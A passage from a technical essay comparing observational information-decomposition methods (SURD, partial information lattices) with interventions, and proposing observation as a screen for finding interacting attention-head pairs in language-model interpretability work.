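The disagreement over observation is older than the work on language models. *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán, 2024) defines causality as information about the future gained by observing the past. Its method, SURD, considers each possible value of the target separately. If variable 1 gives three bits about a value and variable 2 gives one, then one bit is redundant and two are unique to variable 1. Any information the two give together beyond three bits is synergistic. SURD also reports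 a "causality leak", the uncertainty about the target that remains after observing all the variables.

Their case for observation is largely practical. Interventions are costly, sometimes unethical and often impossible, as with the stock market of 2008. Interventions may also push a system out of its natural state, an objection that *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán, 2025) repeats. SURD's results matched the known or expected dependencies in all 17 test cases, which included predator–prey models and turbulent flows, while each of the four older methods failed on several.

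Jansma replies that no measure based on observation alone can capture causes. The two-head example supports him, because a researcher who recorded only B would find that it predicts the output perfectly, and the causality leak would be zero even though B has no effect. The practical arguments also carry less weight for language models, where a researcher can rerun the same prompt as often as needed and change one head at a time. The concern about natural states still matters, since Grant and colleagues showed that interventions can activate pathways a network doesn't normally use.

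Jansma also objects that SURD has too few terms. It has terms for redundancy among single variables but none for redundancy involving larger sets, such as {1,2}{3}.

| Variables | Terms in SURD | Antichains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 11 | 18 |
| 4 | 26 | 166 |
| 5 | 57 | 7,579 |

The number of SURD terms is 2(2ⁿ − 1) − n, leaving out the leak. (Jansma's paper adds n instead of subtracting it, which would give eight terms for two variables.)

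Rule 190, the cellular automaton discussed earlier, shows how the missing terms can mislead a researcher. A cell's next value is (A XOR B) OR C. With random inputs, neither A nor B carries any information about that value on its own. C carries 0.311 bits, A and B together also carry 0.311, and all three carry 0.811. SURD requires the information from a single variable to equal the sum of its unique and redundant terms. Since A and B carry nothing on their own, every redundant term must be zero, and the 0.311 bits count as unique to C. This is consistent with SURD's definition of "unique", which compares C only with other single variables. But if A, B and C were heads, a researcher could conclude that C is irreplaceable, even though A and B together provide just as much information.

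Jansma is therefore right that SURD merges different kinds of sharing. The size of the full lattice is a weaker argument, because his minimum rule allows at most 31 nonzero atoms for five variables, fewer than SURD's 57 terms.

Riedl and Rosas take a position between the two. They argue that a claim of emergence in an AI system should require evidence of synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They concede that the scores behind the synergistic core cover only pairs of heads, not the full lattice, and warn that synergy in observed data differs from synergy under intervention. Even so, they describe the core as "causally necessary" because of the ablations. The ablations support the claim that the heads are necessary, but not that the synergy between them is.

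They also acknowledge that the choice of measure matters. One alternative defines synergy as the most information about the output that a signal computed from the inputs can carry while carrying none about either input alone. For an AND gate with random inputs, the best such signal is whether the inputs match. This gives a synergy of 0.311 bits, less than under the minimum rule and more than under the method of Yang and colleagues.

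### Using observation as a screen

Observation is most useful for deciding which interventions to try first. If recordings could narrow the search in Llama-3.1-8B to the most promising 1% of head pairs, testing those 5,238 pairs and each head on its own would take about three hours on one GPU instead of ten days. The recordings require only normal runs of the model, and one set of runs covers every pair.

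Such a screen should keep the scores for individual pairs, since a head's average rank doesn't identify its partners. It would also work better with a more specific signal than the length of a head's output. For the IOI task, a researcher could record how much each head directly adds to the logit difference and use the final logit difference as the target. Heads with high redundancy might substitute for each other, and heads with high synergy might depend on each other. Riedl and Rosas suggest sorting heads into a few functional groups, which would make a full information decomposition feasible.

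The screen would miss some joint effects. Pair scores can miss an effect that requires three heads, as in a three-input XOR. Recordings of the intact model contain no case in which the name movers fail, so they can't show how a backup head responds. To estimate how much the screen misses, the researcher could also test a few hundred random pairs that it excluded. If their interactions are as large as those of the selected pairs, the screen is no better than choosing pairs at random.
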